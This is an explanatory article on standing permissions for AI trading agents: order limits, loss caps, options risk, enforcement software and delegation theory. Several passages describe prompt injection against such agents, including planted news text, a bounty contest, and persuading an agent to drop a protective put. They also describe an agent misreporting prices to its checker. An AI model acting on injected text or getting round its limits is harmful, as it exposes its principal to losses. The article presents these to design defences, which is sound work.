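# Pre-authorised action templates for AI agents that must act quickly, as in trading

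## What a pre-authorised action template is

A pre-authorised action template is a permission that a person or firm, called the principal, gives in advance to an AI agent acting on their behalf. It names one kind of action, such as buying shares, and sets the conditions under which the agent may take it without asking. The template is a form of standing authority, which means it covers repeated future actions until it expires or the principal withdraws it. Templates matter most where an opportunity may pass before a person can answer a request, and financial trading is the clearest case.

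The idea has no settled name yet. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes "delegation envelopes", regions of possible action that an institution has authorised beforehand. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) puts similar limits into a signed "agent passport". *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the most detailed version for trading. All three are proposals more than established practice. Armesto and Kolb's paper is conceptual, Uchibeke works for a firm that builds such software, and Shajari tested his design only against a simulated broker. The underlying approach is much older, as Armesto and Kolb point out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of each act.

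### The agent and the market

A language-model agent is software in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, reads information, decides what to do next and uses other programs to do it. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies of language models in trading and related finance. The trading agents it describes repeat a loop of taking in prices and news, consulting a memory of earlier decisions, reasoning about what to trade, sending an order and adjusting to the outcome.

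An order is an instruction to buy or sell. A share has two prices, the bid (the most a buyer currently offers) and the ask (the least a seller will take). A market order, which is an order to trade immediately, generally executes at or near the ask for a buyer and the bid for a seller, according to the US investor guide *Types of Orders*. The gap between the two prices is the spread, and anyone who buys and immediately sells loses it. *The slippage paradox* (2011) defines slippage, a separate cost, as the difference between the price at the moment of decision and the price the broker or trading system then obtains.

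In a short sale, a trader sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The *Investor Bulletin* on short sales by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives the example of a share sold at $60. If the price falls to $40, the trader gains $20 a share. If it rises to $80, the trader loses $20, and the potential loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. Permission to buy shares therefore should not include permission to sell short.

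### The parts of a template

A template first specifies which kinds of action the agent may take. Shajari sorts a trading agent's actions into four groups: gathering information, managing a portfolio, handling orders, and governance, which includes changing the risk rules, switching broker and withdrawing cash. His sample profile allows the agent to place and cancel orders but forbids it to withdraw cash or change its own risk policy. The profile also restricts the agent to the shares of three named companies, and the software must refuse anything else, even if the account and the broker could handle it.

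The template also sets parameter bounds, each of which limits one value, such as size, price or time. A trigger determines when the agent may act, for instance only once a share has fallen to a certain price, or only while the exchange is open. Some brokers already let customers set a trigger, an asset and parameters of this kind and leave the execution to an agent, as Public's *Trading Strategies* (2026) describes. A profit threshold bars the agent from any trade whose expected profit is below a set minimum.

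Bounds of this sort apply to one order at a time, so many small permitted orders can add up to something the principal never meant to allow. Armesto and Kolb state formally that a sequence of actions is authorised only if every step is authorised and a further condition holds for the sequence as a whole. In trading, that condition is usually a cumulative cap, which limits a total such as a day's spending or loss. The passport in Uchibeke limits each transaction to $5,000 and each day's total to $25,000. To enforce a cumulative cap, the software needs an accurate running total as well as the details of the current order.

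Finally, the permission needs an expiry date, a way for the principal to withdraw it sooner, and a record of each request the agent makes and its outcome.

The following template, for a private investor with a brokerage account, has all of these parts.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Kind of action | Buy shares with cash in the account; sell shares bought under this template. No short sales, no borrowing |
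| Instruments and account | Shares on a list that the principal has drawn up; one named account |
| Trigger | Any time the exchange is open and a purchase meets the conditions below |
| Per-action limit | $2,000 for each purchase order |
| Number of orders | Ten purchase orders a day |
| Cap on holdings | $5,000 held at once, at cost, counting orders still open |
| Profit threshold | Expected profit of at least 1% of the order's value, after costs |
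| Expiry | 30 days after the grant |
| Withdrawal | By the principal at any time; the software then cancels open purchase orders |
| Record | Every request, the decision, the reason and the price obtained |

In symbols, let q be the number of shares, p the highest price the agent will pay for each, H the cost of shares already held and of open purchase orders, n the number of purchase orders already sent that day, and g the expected profit in dollars after costs. A purchase passes the numerical conditions when

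- q × p ≤ 2,000
- H + q × p ≤ 5,000
- n < 10
- g ÷ (q × p) ≥ 0.01

Sales do not count towards the ten orders and need not meet the profit threshold, because otherwise an agent that had used up its orders could not sell a falling share. The template sets no direct limit on losses, whereas Shajari's sample profile caps daily losses at 3%.

The last of the four conditions differs from the others because g is a forecast, whereas software can count dollars and orders exactly. In the simplest arrangement, the agent itself makes that forecast. Armesto and Kolb allow for conditions that rest on judgement by requiring a minimum probability that all the conditions hold, and they raise that minimum for more serious actions. A principal who adopted this rule would still need a source of trustworthy probabilities.

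### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent wants to buy 40 shares at no more than $48 each and expects to make $32 on them after costs. It already holds shares that cost $2,500 and has sent three purchase orders that day. Before the order reaches the broker, a separate program holds it and runs a pre-trade check. Uchibeke describes this kind of check as a fixed sequence, which applies here with little change.

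The program first confirms that the template is still in force, then that it covers this kind of action and this share. It then checks the numbers. The order is worth $1,920, under the $2,000 limit, and would raise holdings to $4,420, under the $5,000 limit. It is the fourth purchase of the day, and the expected profit is about 1.7%. Every condition holds, so the program sends the order to the broker, records the decision and reports the result to the principal.

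If the agent had asked for 45 shares, the order would have come to $2,160 and broken the per-action limit. The program can then refuse the order or escalate it to a person for a decision. A principal can set a different threshold for each response. In Shajari's profile, the agent may place orders of up to $20,000 alone, needs a person's approval above that, and may not exceed $30,000. Escalation is less developed than refusal. Uchibeke's specification includes it, but his reference software did not yet carry it out.

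The person who receives an escalated order may approve it, reject it or fail to answer in time. If no answer comes, the software in the scheme from *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) either ends the request or keeps it on hold. Holding an order is risky in a market. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) warns that conditions may change between proposal and execution, and that an approval may cover an earlier version of the action. A principal who approves a ten o'clock order at noon may be relying on an outdated price, so the program should repeat the check with current prices and totals after the approval. In the example template, a purchase that breaks a bound goes to the principal and lapses at the close of trading if the principal hasn't answered.

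If the agent asks to sell a share short and no template covers this, the program refuses by default. The principal therefore doesn't have to list every unwanted action beforehand, which would be impractical. Uchibeke extends default refusal to technical failure, so the program also refuses if the permission has expired or it cannot find the rules that apply. His software keeps a signed and dated record of each decision with a reason code, so that the principal can later tell whether an order was refused because it was over the limit or because no rule allowed it.

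### Why the permission comes first

A template falls between approval of each action and unrestricted discretion. With approval of each action, the agent proposes and then waits for a person to agree, whereas an agent with unrestricted discretion trades on its own judgement alone. How much freedom a template gives depends on its numerical limits. If the principal raised both the limit on each order and the cap on holdings to $2 million, the agent of most private investors could spend all the cash in the account on any listed share that it expected to rise by enough.

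The main argument against having the principal approve each trade is the delay. Suppose a share is offered at $48 and the agent expects to make 1.2% on it, or about 58 cents. If the price rises by 20 cents while the principal reads the message, the expected profit drops to about 0.8%, which is below the threshold, and the trade no longer qualifies. If the agent had set a maximum price of $48, it buys nothing and the principal loses the opportunity. With a market order, it buys at the higher price and the principal pays the difference. The SEC's *Understanding Order Types* cautions that even an immediate market order often goes through at a price other than the latest quote, because other people's orders may arrive first. An automatic check adds little to this delay. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 decisions.

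People also have limited attention for approvals. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face too many prompts click "approve" by reflex. It proposes blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending only the rest to a person. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) adds that agents may act faster than review allows, and that frequent checkpoints can become routine approvals. On this view, a principal who approves fifty trades a day may exercise less control than one who carefully considers a single template.

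The argument from speed does not apply to all trading, however. An investor who means to hold a share for ten years loses little by waiting an hour for a person to approve the purchase. A template is worth using when the expected gain is small compared with how far the price may move before a person answers.

### Older permissions and the language model

Investors have long given brokers instructions in advance. A limit order sets a price, and the broker may buy only at that price or lower, or sell only at that price or higher. A stop order sets a trigger price. Once the market reaches it, the order becomes a market order, which the SEC bulletin stresses can be filled at a price quite different from the trigger. Both kinds can expire at a set time, such as the end of the trading day. These orders therefore already use parameter bounds, triggers and time limits. They differ from a template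 in that the investor chooses the share, the quantity and whether to buy or sell, and the order ends once the broker has filled it, whereas under a template the agent makes those choices itself, repeatedly.

A discretionary mandate comes closer, because the customer lets a broker decide what to trade, but the broker's firm must supervise those decisions. *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a rule from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, requires the customer to authorise a named individual in writing. The firm must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and frequently review the account for trading that is excessive for that account. The rule does not apply when the broker chooses only the price or timing of an order for a definite amount of a named security.

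In form, a template most closely resembles spending authority within a firm, where a manager may sign for purchases up to a set sum and must ask above it. Shajari observes that supervision, professional duty and fear of losing one's job or reputation also restrain an employee, who may decline to do something the rules allow because it looks wrong in the circumstances. An agent has no career to lose, and a firm cannot assume that it will show the same restraint. The World Economic Forum likewise compares bringing in an agent to hiring an employee, but only in structure. A limit that works well for a manager may be too loose for an agent, because the firm cannot rely on habit and conscience to supplement it.

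Language models add a further difficulty because their instructions and much of the material they read are both in ordinary language. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in a web page, message or news item that the agent will read, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. Such text can also lead the agent to ignore limits written into its own instructions. Separate software that the model cannot change or bypass therefore has to enforce the template's limits.

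Uchibeke reports a public contest, with a $5,000 bounty, in which people tried to trick an agent into forbidden actions. Under a permissive policy, they manipulated the model in 74.6% of attempts. Under a restrictive policy, which the software enforced even if the model had been manipulated, none of 879 attempts succeeded. The figures come from the system's maker, and the two groups of attackers were comparable but not identical. The results cover only actions that the policy forbade, and Uchibeke does not claim protection against harmful actions within the permitted scope. A false news item could still lead an agent to buy $2,000 of the wrong share, provided the share is on the list and the agent predicts a large enough rise.

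## What limits on size, price and number can guarantee

The example template limits how much and how often the agent buys, but none of its limits measures loss. A principal usually cares most about the worst-case loss, the most the account can lose through actions that satisfy every condition of the template.

When the agent buys shares outright with cash, a single $2,000 order can lose about $2,000 at most, because a share's price can't fall below zero. Over many purchases, the worst-case loss depends on how the limits combine, and it can be far larger than any figure in the template.

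### What each kind of bound stops

| Bound | Loss it stops | Loss it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | One very large mistaken purchase | Many permitted purchases that each lose money |
| Price | Paying more than a set price | A fall in price after the purchase |
| Permitted instruments | Losses on anything off the list | Losses on anything on the list |
| Frequency | A faulty program that sends hundreds of orders in a minute | A steady loss at the permitted pace |
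| Position | Having too much money in the market when prices fall | New losses after the agent sells and buys again |
| Cumulative spending | Costs and losses on purchases beyond the permitted total | Loss of the whole permitted total |
| Cumulative loss | Further trading once losses reach the cap | A sudden fall that passes the cap before the agent can sell |

A price bound applies only at the moment of purchase. A maximum of $48 does not protect the principal if the share falls to $40 the next day. Similarly, the list of permitted instruments can keep the agent out of obscure shares that are hard to sell, but the shares of a well-known company can still halve in value.

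Limits on frequency and size have to be used together, because an agent limited to ten orders a day could still place ten enormous ones. Together, the two limits in the example template cap purchases at $20,000 a day, or $100,000 over a five-day week. A principal who finds this too much can limit the total directly. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) proposes a standard format for agents' permissions and gives the example of orders of up to $2,000 each, with a total of no more than $50,000 a week, half of what the example template allows.

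### What the example template can lose

Suppose the agent buys $2,000 of shares, sells them soon afterwards at an unchanged market price, and does this ten times a day. If the spread, slippage and fees come to 0.3% of each purchase, the account loses $6 per round trip and $60 a day, or $1,200 over 20 trading days, which is roughly the life of the template. The agent has broken no limit, because it never held more than $2,000 of shares and it met the profit threshold each time with its own forecast of a 1% profit. A weekly spending cap of $50,000 would reduce the loss from $300 to $150 a week, since trading costs are proportional to the amount traded.

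Falling prices can do more damage. The $5,000 cap on holdings limits how much money is at risk at once, but the agent can refill the position after each loss. It might buy shares for $2,000, $2,000 and $1,000, sell them all at a loss of $250 after a 5% fall, and start again from zero. Ten orders a day are enough for three full positions, so the account could lose $750 in a day and $5,250 in seven trading days, which is more than the cap, even though its holdings never exceeded $5,000.

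In the worst case, every purchase becomes almost worthless before the agent sells it, and the loss under the template is $20,000 for each trading day or the cash in the account, whichever is smaller. An investor with $15,000 in the account could lose all of it. The ban on borrowing and short selling, together with the amount of money the principal has made available to the agent, ultimately limits the loss. A separate account that holds only what the principal can afford to lose may therefore protect the principal better than several of the numerical limits.

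To limit the total more tightly, the template needs a cumulative loss cap. For example, the principal could require the software to stop all purchases and sell the holdings once the account has lost $300 since the template began. The software has to count falls in the value of shares the agent still holds as well as losses on completed sales. Otherwise the agent could avoid the cap by never selling a losing share.

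The period a cap covers matters as much as its amount. A cap of $300 a day allows $6,000 of losses over 20 trading days. If the software recalculated the 3% daily cap in Shajari's profile each morning, an account that lost just under 3% on each of 20 days would shrink by about 46%. A daily cap gives a person time to notice and step in, but only a cap over the whole life of the permission limits the total loss.

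Even a loss cap over the whole period can fail when the price gaps, meaning that it jumps from one level to another with no trading in between. Suppose the agent holds 125 shares that closed at $40, worth $5,000, and bad news overnight makes them open at $30. The account has lost $1,250 despite a $300 cap. Selling automatically at the cap doesn't help, because nobody was buying at the prices between $40 and $30. If the shares had become worthless overnight and the account had already lost almost $300, the total loss would have been just under $5,300. The principal needs both a position cap, which limits how far a gap can overshoot the loss cap, and a loss cap, which prevents the agent from refilling the position indefinitely.

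### When a small order carries a large loss

An order's size limits its loss only when the agent buys something outright. If the agent sells 40 borrowed shares short at $50 each, the order is worth $2,000, but a rise to $150 costs the account $4,000. A check on share orders can easily prevent this by refusing every short sale. With options, an order with this problem can look almost the same as one without it.

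An option is a contract that in the United States usually covers 100 shares. A put option gives its holder the right to sell the shares at a fixed price, called the strike, on or before an expiry date. The buyer pays a premium and can lose no more than that. The seller keeps the premium but must buy the shares at the strike if the holder asks, however far the market price has fallen. A call option gives its holder the right to buy the shares at the strike, and its seller must deliver them at that price if the holder asks, however far the market price has risen.

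Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined 26 systems through which language models can trade options or advise on them. Their main example is a put spread. The agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95. Both puts cover 100 shares of the same stock and expire on the same date. The agent receives $1 a share more for the put it sells than it pays for the other. If the stock becomes worthless, the agent must buy the shares at $100 but can sell them at $95. It loses $5 a share, less the $1 it received, so the most it can lose is $400.

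If the $95 put is missing and the shares are worthless at expiry, the agent must buy them at $100 with no right to sell them at $95. It loses $99 a share, or $9,900 in total.

| Share price at expiry | Put spread | Without the $95 put |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | gains $100 | gains $100 |
| $98 | loses $100 | loses $100 |
| $90 | loses $400 | loses $900 |
| $60 | loses $400 | loses $3,900 |
| $0 | loses $400 | loses $9,900 |

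The last column keeps the $1 receipt fixed. An agent that never bought the protective put would also save the premium, so its losses would be slightly smaller than those shown, but its worst case would still be many times $400.

The two positions give the same result unless the share falls below $95, so months of trading may show no difference except that the unprotected agent saves the cost of the put each time. Wang and Saxena point out that an attacker could persuade an agent to drop the protective put by telling it, truthfully, that such puts usually expire worthless. A filter for lies or hidden instructions would not catch this.

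A size limit would not catch the change either. A limit of one contract allows both versions, and so does a spending limit, because the agent receives money when it opens either position. Even a single uncovered call has no maximum loss, because the share price can rise without limit. Of the 13 systems in which Wang and Saxena found that losses could be unlimited, four enforced a cap on order size.

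The remedy is to calculate the worst-case loss of the order itself. This is straightforward for options on one share with one expiry date, because the result at expiry, plotted against the share price, is a series of straight lines that can change direction only at a strike. The software therefore needs to check only the result at a share price of zero and at each strike, and whether losses keep growing above the highest strike. It finds a maximum loss of $400 for the put spread and $9,900 for the uncovered put. Losses on an uncovered call keep growing as the share price rises, so the software refuses the order.

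Wang and Saxena recommend that the broker calculate this figure for the whole order and for each option in it, and refuse the order if any loss is unlimited or above the account's cap. They include each option separately because the market might complete only half of a spread. Taken literally, their rule would also ban the ordinary put spread from any account with a cap below $9,900, since the sold put alone can lose that much. Another solution, used by one of the systems in their study, is to send the two halves as a single order that the market completes together.

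The example template avoids the problem by allowing only cash purchases of shares. Here the kind of action a template permits matters more than any of its numerical limits.

### How software should apply the limits

A prompt injection can make an agent ignore limits in its own instructions, so Wang and Saxena count a limit as fully enforced only when code, configuration or the broker's own rules apply it outside the model. The separate program that checks the limits must also be the agent's only route to the broker, because an agent that holds the account password could bypass the check.

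The program must also get its numbers independently of the agent. Suppose the agent asks for 45 shares and reports their price as $40 when it is really $48. A program that accepts the agent's price calculates a cost of $1,800 and approves an order that will cost $2,160. The program should take the price from the broker, keep its own record of holdings, and specify the unit of every number, because a position cap doesn't work if the software confuses dollars with shares. Wang and Saxena similarly warn that a false maximum-loss figure from a compromised tool can disable the check meant to limit the loss. They also advise brokers to reject orders priced too far from current quotes, which would catch some errors that a fixed maximum price misses.

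Most of the example template fits the format in Madhira, which has four basic types of condition. Numerical limits cover the size of an order, a time window covers trading hours, and a list of allowed values covers the permitted shares. The fourth type, a text pattern, could restrict the agent to accounts whose names begin in a certain way. Every condition must hold, and a firm that receives the permission may apply stricter limits but not looser ones. If one agent passes its permission to another, the copy cannot be wider than the original. These rules do not limit total spending, because an agent that gave its $2,000 permission to five others would create five valid copies, which together could spend $10,000.

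Enforcing a limit on the agents' combined total requires a record that they all share. Madhira therefore adds an optional cumulative limit, for which the permission names where the running total is kept. The program checks the order against the ordinary limits and then checks whether the new total would stay within the cap. Madhira only proposes this format and leaves its implementation and testing to later work.

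Two orders sent at the same moment can exceed the $5,000 cap even if the recorded total is accurate. Suppose the agent holds shares that cost $2,500 and sends two buy orders for $1,920 each. If the program reads the total for both orders before it updates the record, it calculates $4,420 each time and approves both, which brings the holdings to $6,340. To prevent this, the program must check each order and reserve its cost in one indivisible step, before the order goes to the broker. The second order would then raise the total from $4,420 to $6,340, so the program rejects it.

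If the broker rejects the first order or completes only part of it, the program releases the unused money. If the broker does not reply, the program should keep the money reserved until it learns what happened, because the order may still go through. A firm that runs several checking programs can instead divide the total among them in advance, for example $2,500 each for two programs. The programs then don't have to consult each other about every order, but one may run out while the other still has money. Madhira describes such a scheme and warns that programs holding allowances at the same time may together temporarily exceed the intended total.

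Missing information should also lead to refusal. If the price feed fails and the software treats the missing price as zero, an order for 10,000 shares appears to cost nothing and passes every limit on spending. Under the rules in Madhira, the program refuses a request if a value it needs is absent, if it does not recognise a type of condition, or if it cannot obtain a recent enough running total. The principal may miss a good trade, but that costs much less than a purchase of unknown size.

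Refusing a sale is more dangerous than refusing a purchase, because the principal remains exposed to a falling price. A $2,000 limit on sales would force an agent with $5,000 of shares to send three orders to sell them all, so the example template limits only the size of purchases. The program must still check that the agent holds enough shares for each sale, excluding any already offered in other open orders. Otherwise an agent with 100 shares could send two orders to sell 100 each and end up with a short sale. If the price is missing, the program can still check the number of shares, but the sale might go through at a very poor price, so this is a good case for a person to decide.

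With options, a sale can also increase the risk. An agent that holds the put spread could sell its $95 put and describe this as closing a position, even though the sale raises the worst-case loss from $400 to $9,900. Buying back the $100 put would instead remove the danger. A sound exemption would therefore allow any order, whether a purchase or a sale, that reduces the worst-case loss.

### How wide a bound should be

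These calculations show what a given limit allows, but the principal still has to choose the limit. One that is too low prevents the agent from using what it knows about a good opportunity, while one that is too high lets the agent's own preferences determine the result. Economists call this the delegation problem, which Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a version in which the principal chooses a set of permitted decisions, and a better-informed agent with different preferences picks the one it likes best. The principal cannot promise payments that depend on the choice, an assumption that suits a software agent because a bonus would not motivate it.

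In the simplest case, the right size for an order, s, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent knows s, but the principal does not. The agent always wants to buy s + b, so b measures its bias towards large orders. If the order has size a, the principal's loss is (a − s)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. This loss is a penalty for choosing the wrong size, not an amount of money.

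With full discretion, the agent always overbuys by b, so the expected loss is b², or 0.040 for b = 0.2. If the principal instead fixes the size of every order, the best choice is the average, 0.5, and the expected loss is the variance of s, which is 1/12 or about 0.083. Full discretion is therefore better than none for an agent with this bias, because ignoring the agent's knowledge adds more to the expected loss than the bias does.

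Now suppose the principal sets a cap, c. When s is below c − b, the agent gets the size it wants and the loss is b². When s is higher, the agent buys c and the loss is (c − s)². Averaged over all values of s, the expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] ÷ 3

As the cap c rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². This rate is zero at c = 1 − b, which is therefore the best cap. The expected loss at that cap is b² − (4/3)b³. For b = 0.2, the best cap is 0.8 and the expected loss is about 0.029.

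| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with best cap | Loss with fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, explain the intuition for a more general version of this result, which is that the best cap is the size the principal would choose knowing only that the cap will bind. With b = 0.2, the agent reaches the cap of 0.8 whenever the right size is above 0.6, and the average right size between 0.6 and 1 is 0.8. In dollars, if the right size lies anywhere between zero and $2,500 and the agent always wants $500 too much, the best limit is $2,000, the figure in the example template.

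A cap corrects the bias only in large orders. In the 60% of cases where the right size is below 0.6, the agent still buys 0.2 too much. These cases account for 0.024 of the remaining 0.029, or about four-fifths.

According to Ball and Gao, Holmström proved that no other set of permitted sizes does better than this one under these assumptions. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, allowed the bias to change with the circumstances. Ball and Gao report that the paper found a continuous range of permitted sizes is still best if the bias changes only a little, but two permitted sizes are best if it changes a lot. Alonso and Matouschek showed more generally that a continuous range is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

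Several of the assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. The principal may not know how the right sizes are distributed, and the form of the best rule depends on that distribution. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives an example that amounts to right sizes of 0.4 and 0.9, equally likely, with an agent that always wants 0.1 more than the right size. If the principal permits only those two sizes, the agent picks the right one each time. The best cap, 0.9, leaves the smaller order 0.1 too large, for an expected loss of 0.005. A template could likewise allow only two order sizes, one small and one large.

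Jia shows that if the principal knows only the average, a cap drawn at random from a suitable distribution and announced to the agent guarantees a better result than any fixed cap. Every fixed cap works badly for some distribution of right sizes, and the random draw hedges against this. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) also arrives at a random cap for some cases in which the bias varies. Software could easily draw such a cap, but a principal might find it hard to explain to an auditor why the limit halved from one day to the next.

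The bias of a language model is also hard to know. It may change with the wording of a request or a new version of the model, and it may lead the agent to buy too little instead of too much. *Delegation and Discretion* (Armstrong, 1995) considers a principal who is unsure of the agent's preferences. Tighter limits restrain an untrustworthy agent but also prevent a trustworthy one from acting well. Testing an agent before setting its limits can show whether a wider limit is safe, a benefit that the simple model leaves out.

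The model also assumes that the agent knows the right size, but a language model may be wrong about it. An agent that buys too much half the time and too little the other half has no bias for a cap to correct. Ball and Gao find that when a slightly biased agent can learn the right size only with effort, the best rule also bans a range of middle sizes. The ban discourages the agent from staying ignorant and choosing a safe average. It works only if the agent weighs its effort against the result, and it is far from clear that a language model does so consistently.

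Squared loss treats buying too much and buying too little as equally bad. Many investors would disagree, because buying too little only means missing some profit. If an excess is four times as bad as a shortfall of the same size, the same calculation gives a best cap of 1 − 2b. For b = 0.2, the cap is 0.6, or $1,500 instead of $2,000.

Perhaps the most serious difference is that the theory concerns one decision, while a trading agent can split its order. If the right size is $2,250 and the agent would choose $2,750, it can buy $2,000 and then $750, so the limit on each order has no effect. For the cap to work, the principal would have to apply it to the agent's total purchases of one stock over a period such as a day.

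Theory also gives some support for limiting totals across different decisions. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers two decisions, each with a right size that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. When the bias is at least 0.5, separate caps would leave the agent no discretion, but a shared budget still makes use of its knowledge. The agent wants too much of both, so it uses the whole budget, but it agrees with the principal about which need is greater and divides the budget accordingly. For smaller biases, the best rule is more complicated than any combination of separate caps and a shared budget.

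Finally, the theory minimises the average loss from an agent with steady preferences. An attacker who controls the agent can change those preferences, and may make it buy the largest permitted amount every time. The principal can use 1 − b as a first estimate for the size of an order, but should lower it if the whole template's worst-case loss is more than the account can bear.

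## What a profit threshold can and cannot decide

The 1% profit threshold in the example template protects the principal only to the extent that the profit forecast is accurate. The principal needs to know who computes the expected profit, which prices they use, and which costs they deduct.

### Where the estimate comes from

The calculation is easiest in arbitrage, where a trader buys something in one market and immediately sells it for more in another. Hummingbot's *Arbitrage Executor*, part of a program for automated cryptocurrency trading, applies a profit threshold to such trades. It adds fees and the blockchain's transaction charge to the purchase cost, subtracts fees from the sale proceeds, and divides the profit by the total cost. It trades if the result is above the user's minimum, which is 0.4% in one example.

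Suppose 1,000 tokens cost $500 in one market, plus $0.55 in charges, and would sell for $504 in the other, less a $0.50 fee. The profit is $2.95, or 0.59%, so the trade passes. If the selling price slips by 0.3% before the second order goes through, the profit falls to $1.44, or 0.29%. The documentation lists slippage and delay as considerations, but the formula does not include them. Hummingbot's *amm_arb*, a similar strategy, lets the user add a margin for slippage in each market. But by default, the margin in the second market is zero, and the program waits for the first order to go through before sending the second, which gives the price time to move.

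Both prices in an arbitrage exist when the software makes the calculation, so a second program can repeat it exactly. When an agent buys shares to sell later, the selling price is a forecast, but a second program can still check the purchase price and the costs. Suppose the bid is $47.90 and the ask is $48.10, and the agent expects both to be 70 cents higher by the afternoon. Measured from the midpoint of $48, the gain is 1.46%. But the agent has to buy at $48.10 and sell at the later bid of $48.60, which is a gain of 1.04%. Fees of 0.1% reduce this to 0.94%, so the order fails the threshold. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a framework for testing trading agents on past data, likewise argues that tests should include spreads and fees instead of assuming trades at the midpoint.

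No such check can show whether the forecast of 70 cents is reliable. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested several language models as traders, and no run had a statistically significant alpha, which is the return left after accounting for the agent's exposure to the overall market. The agents bought the shares with the best news, but the news score they relied on had no predictive value. Although the tests cover only three market periods, a cautious principal should assume that an agent's average trade idea makes nothing before costs and loses money after them, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

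### Why the orders that pass are overestimated

Even if the agent's estimates are right on average, the orders that pass the threshold will do worse than estimated, because an estimate that is too high is more likely to pass than one that is too low. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved a version of this for a person who always picks the option with the highest estimate. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, extended the idea to any option chosen because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold, which is how a template selects orders.

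The effect grows with the number of options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options that are all equally good. The highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. If an agent examines ten shares whose true expected profit is zero, and its estimates have a standard error of 1%, the share with the highest estimate will appear to make 1.54% on average. A single share would pass a 1% threshold 16% of the time, but at least one of the ten will pass about 82% of the time, and if the agent examines enough shares, it will almost always find one that passes.

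The overestimate shrinks slowly as the true differences between options grow, because the agent becomes more likely to pick a good one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54 standard errors for three options whose true values are one standard error apart. Smith and Winkler had first reported 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation.

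### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the principal knew about such opportunities beforehand. Suppose the true expected profits of the opportunities an agent considers are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Suppose also that the agent's estimate x equals the true value plus a normal error that is independent of the true value and has mean zero and standard deviation σ.

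The estimates then vary for two reasons, and their variance is τ² + σ². Only the part τ² reflects real differences between opportunities. On average, therefore, only a fraction k of the distance between an estimate and the mean is real, where

k = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

and the true expected profit of an opportunity with estimate x is, on average,

μ + k(x − μ)

Suppose the average opportunity loses 0.2% after costs, true values have a spread of 0.5%, and the estimation error is 1%. Then k = 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2. An estimate of 1% is 1.2 points above the mean. Adding a fifth of that distance, 0.24 points, to the mean gives a true expectation of only 0.04%. On a $2,000 order, the principal should expect 80 cents, not the $20 the agent expects. The estimate has to be 2.3% for the true expectation to be 0.3%.

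| Typical error in the estimate | True expectation when the estimate is 1% | Estimate needed for a true expectation of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.76% | 0.43% |
| 0.5% | 0.40% | 0.80% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 2.30% |
| 2% | −0.13% | 8.30% |

A 1% threshold is therefore strict for an accurate forecaster but of little use to a poor one. With a forecast error of 1%, about 14% of opportunities pass. The estimated profit on these averages 1.57%, but the true expected profit averages only 0.15%. Raising the threshold to 2.3% lets through only about 1.3% of opportunities.

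The correction can also change which of two orders is better. If the first order has an estimate of 1.2% with an error of 1%, its implied true expectation is 0.08%. If the second has an estimate of 0.6% with an error of 0.25%, its implied true expectation is 0.44%. A 1% threshold on the uncorrected figures accepts the first order and rejects the second.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) tested this kind of correction on 10,000 simulated experiments. Among the results that passed a threshold, the uncorrected estimates were too high on average and the corrected ones were not, whatever the threshold. But the simulation's correction used the true values of μ and τ. Ben-Haim objects that in practice nobody knows where to get these distributions. A principal can estimate them from an agent's past forecasts and results, but a new agent has no such record.

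Ben-Haim's alternative measures how large an error an option can withstand, in units of its typical error, before its value falls below an acceptable minimum. It doesn't require a distribution of true values. If the principal wants an order to return at least 0.3% even after an error twice the typical 1%, the estimate must be at least 2.3%, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. With a typical error of 0.5%, this rule would require 1.3% and the correction only 0.8%. The rule is easier to apply, but the principal still has to know how large the errors usually are and choose how many typical errors to allow for.

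Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, show that a threshold may achieve little when forecasts are weak. They used a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. An agent's edge is its estimated probability of the event minus the contract's price. Wang and colleagues replayed their own trading agent's archived forecasts under five rules.

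| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| Trade on any positive edge, $10 each | 58 | −10.7% |
| Trade on an edge above five points, $10 each | 48 | −9.3% |
| Trade on any positive edge, with stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | −55.5% |
| Apply the full set of risk checks, $10 each | 42 | −4.7% |
| Apply the same checks, with stakes set by a formula | 42 | +15.9% |

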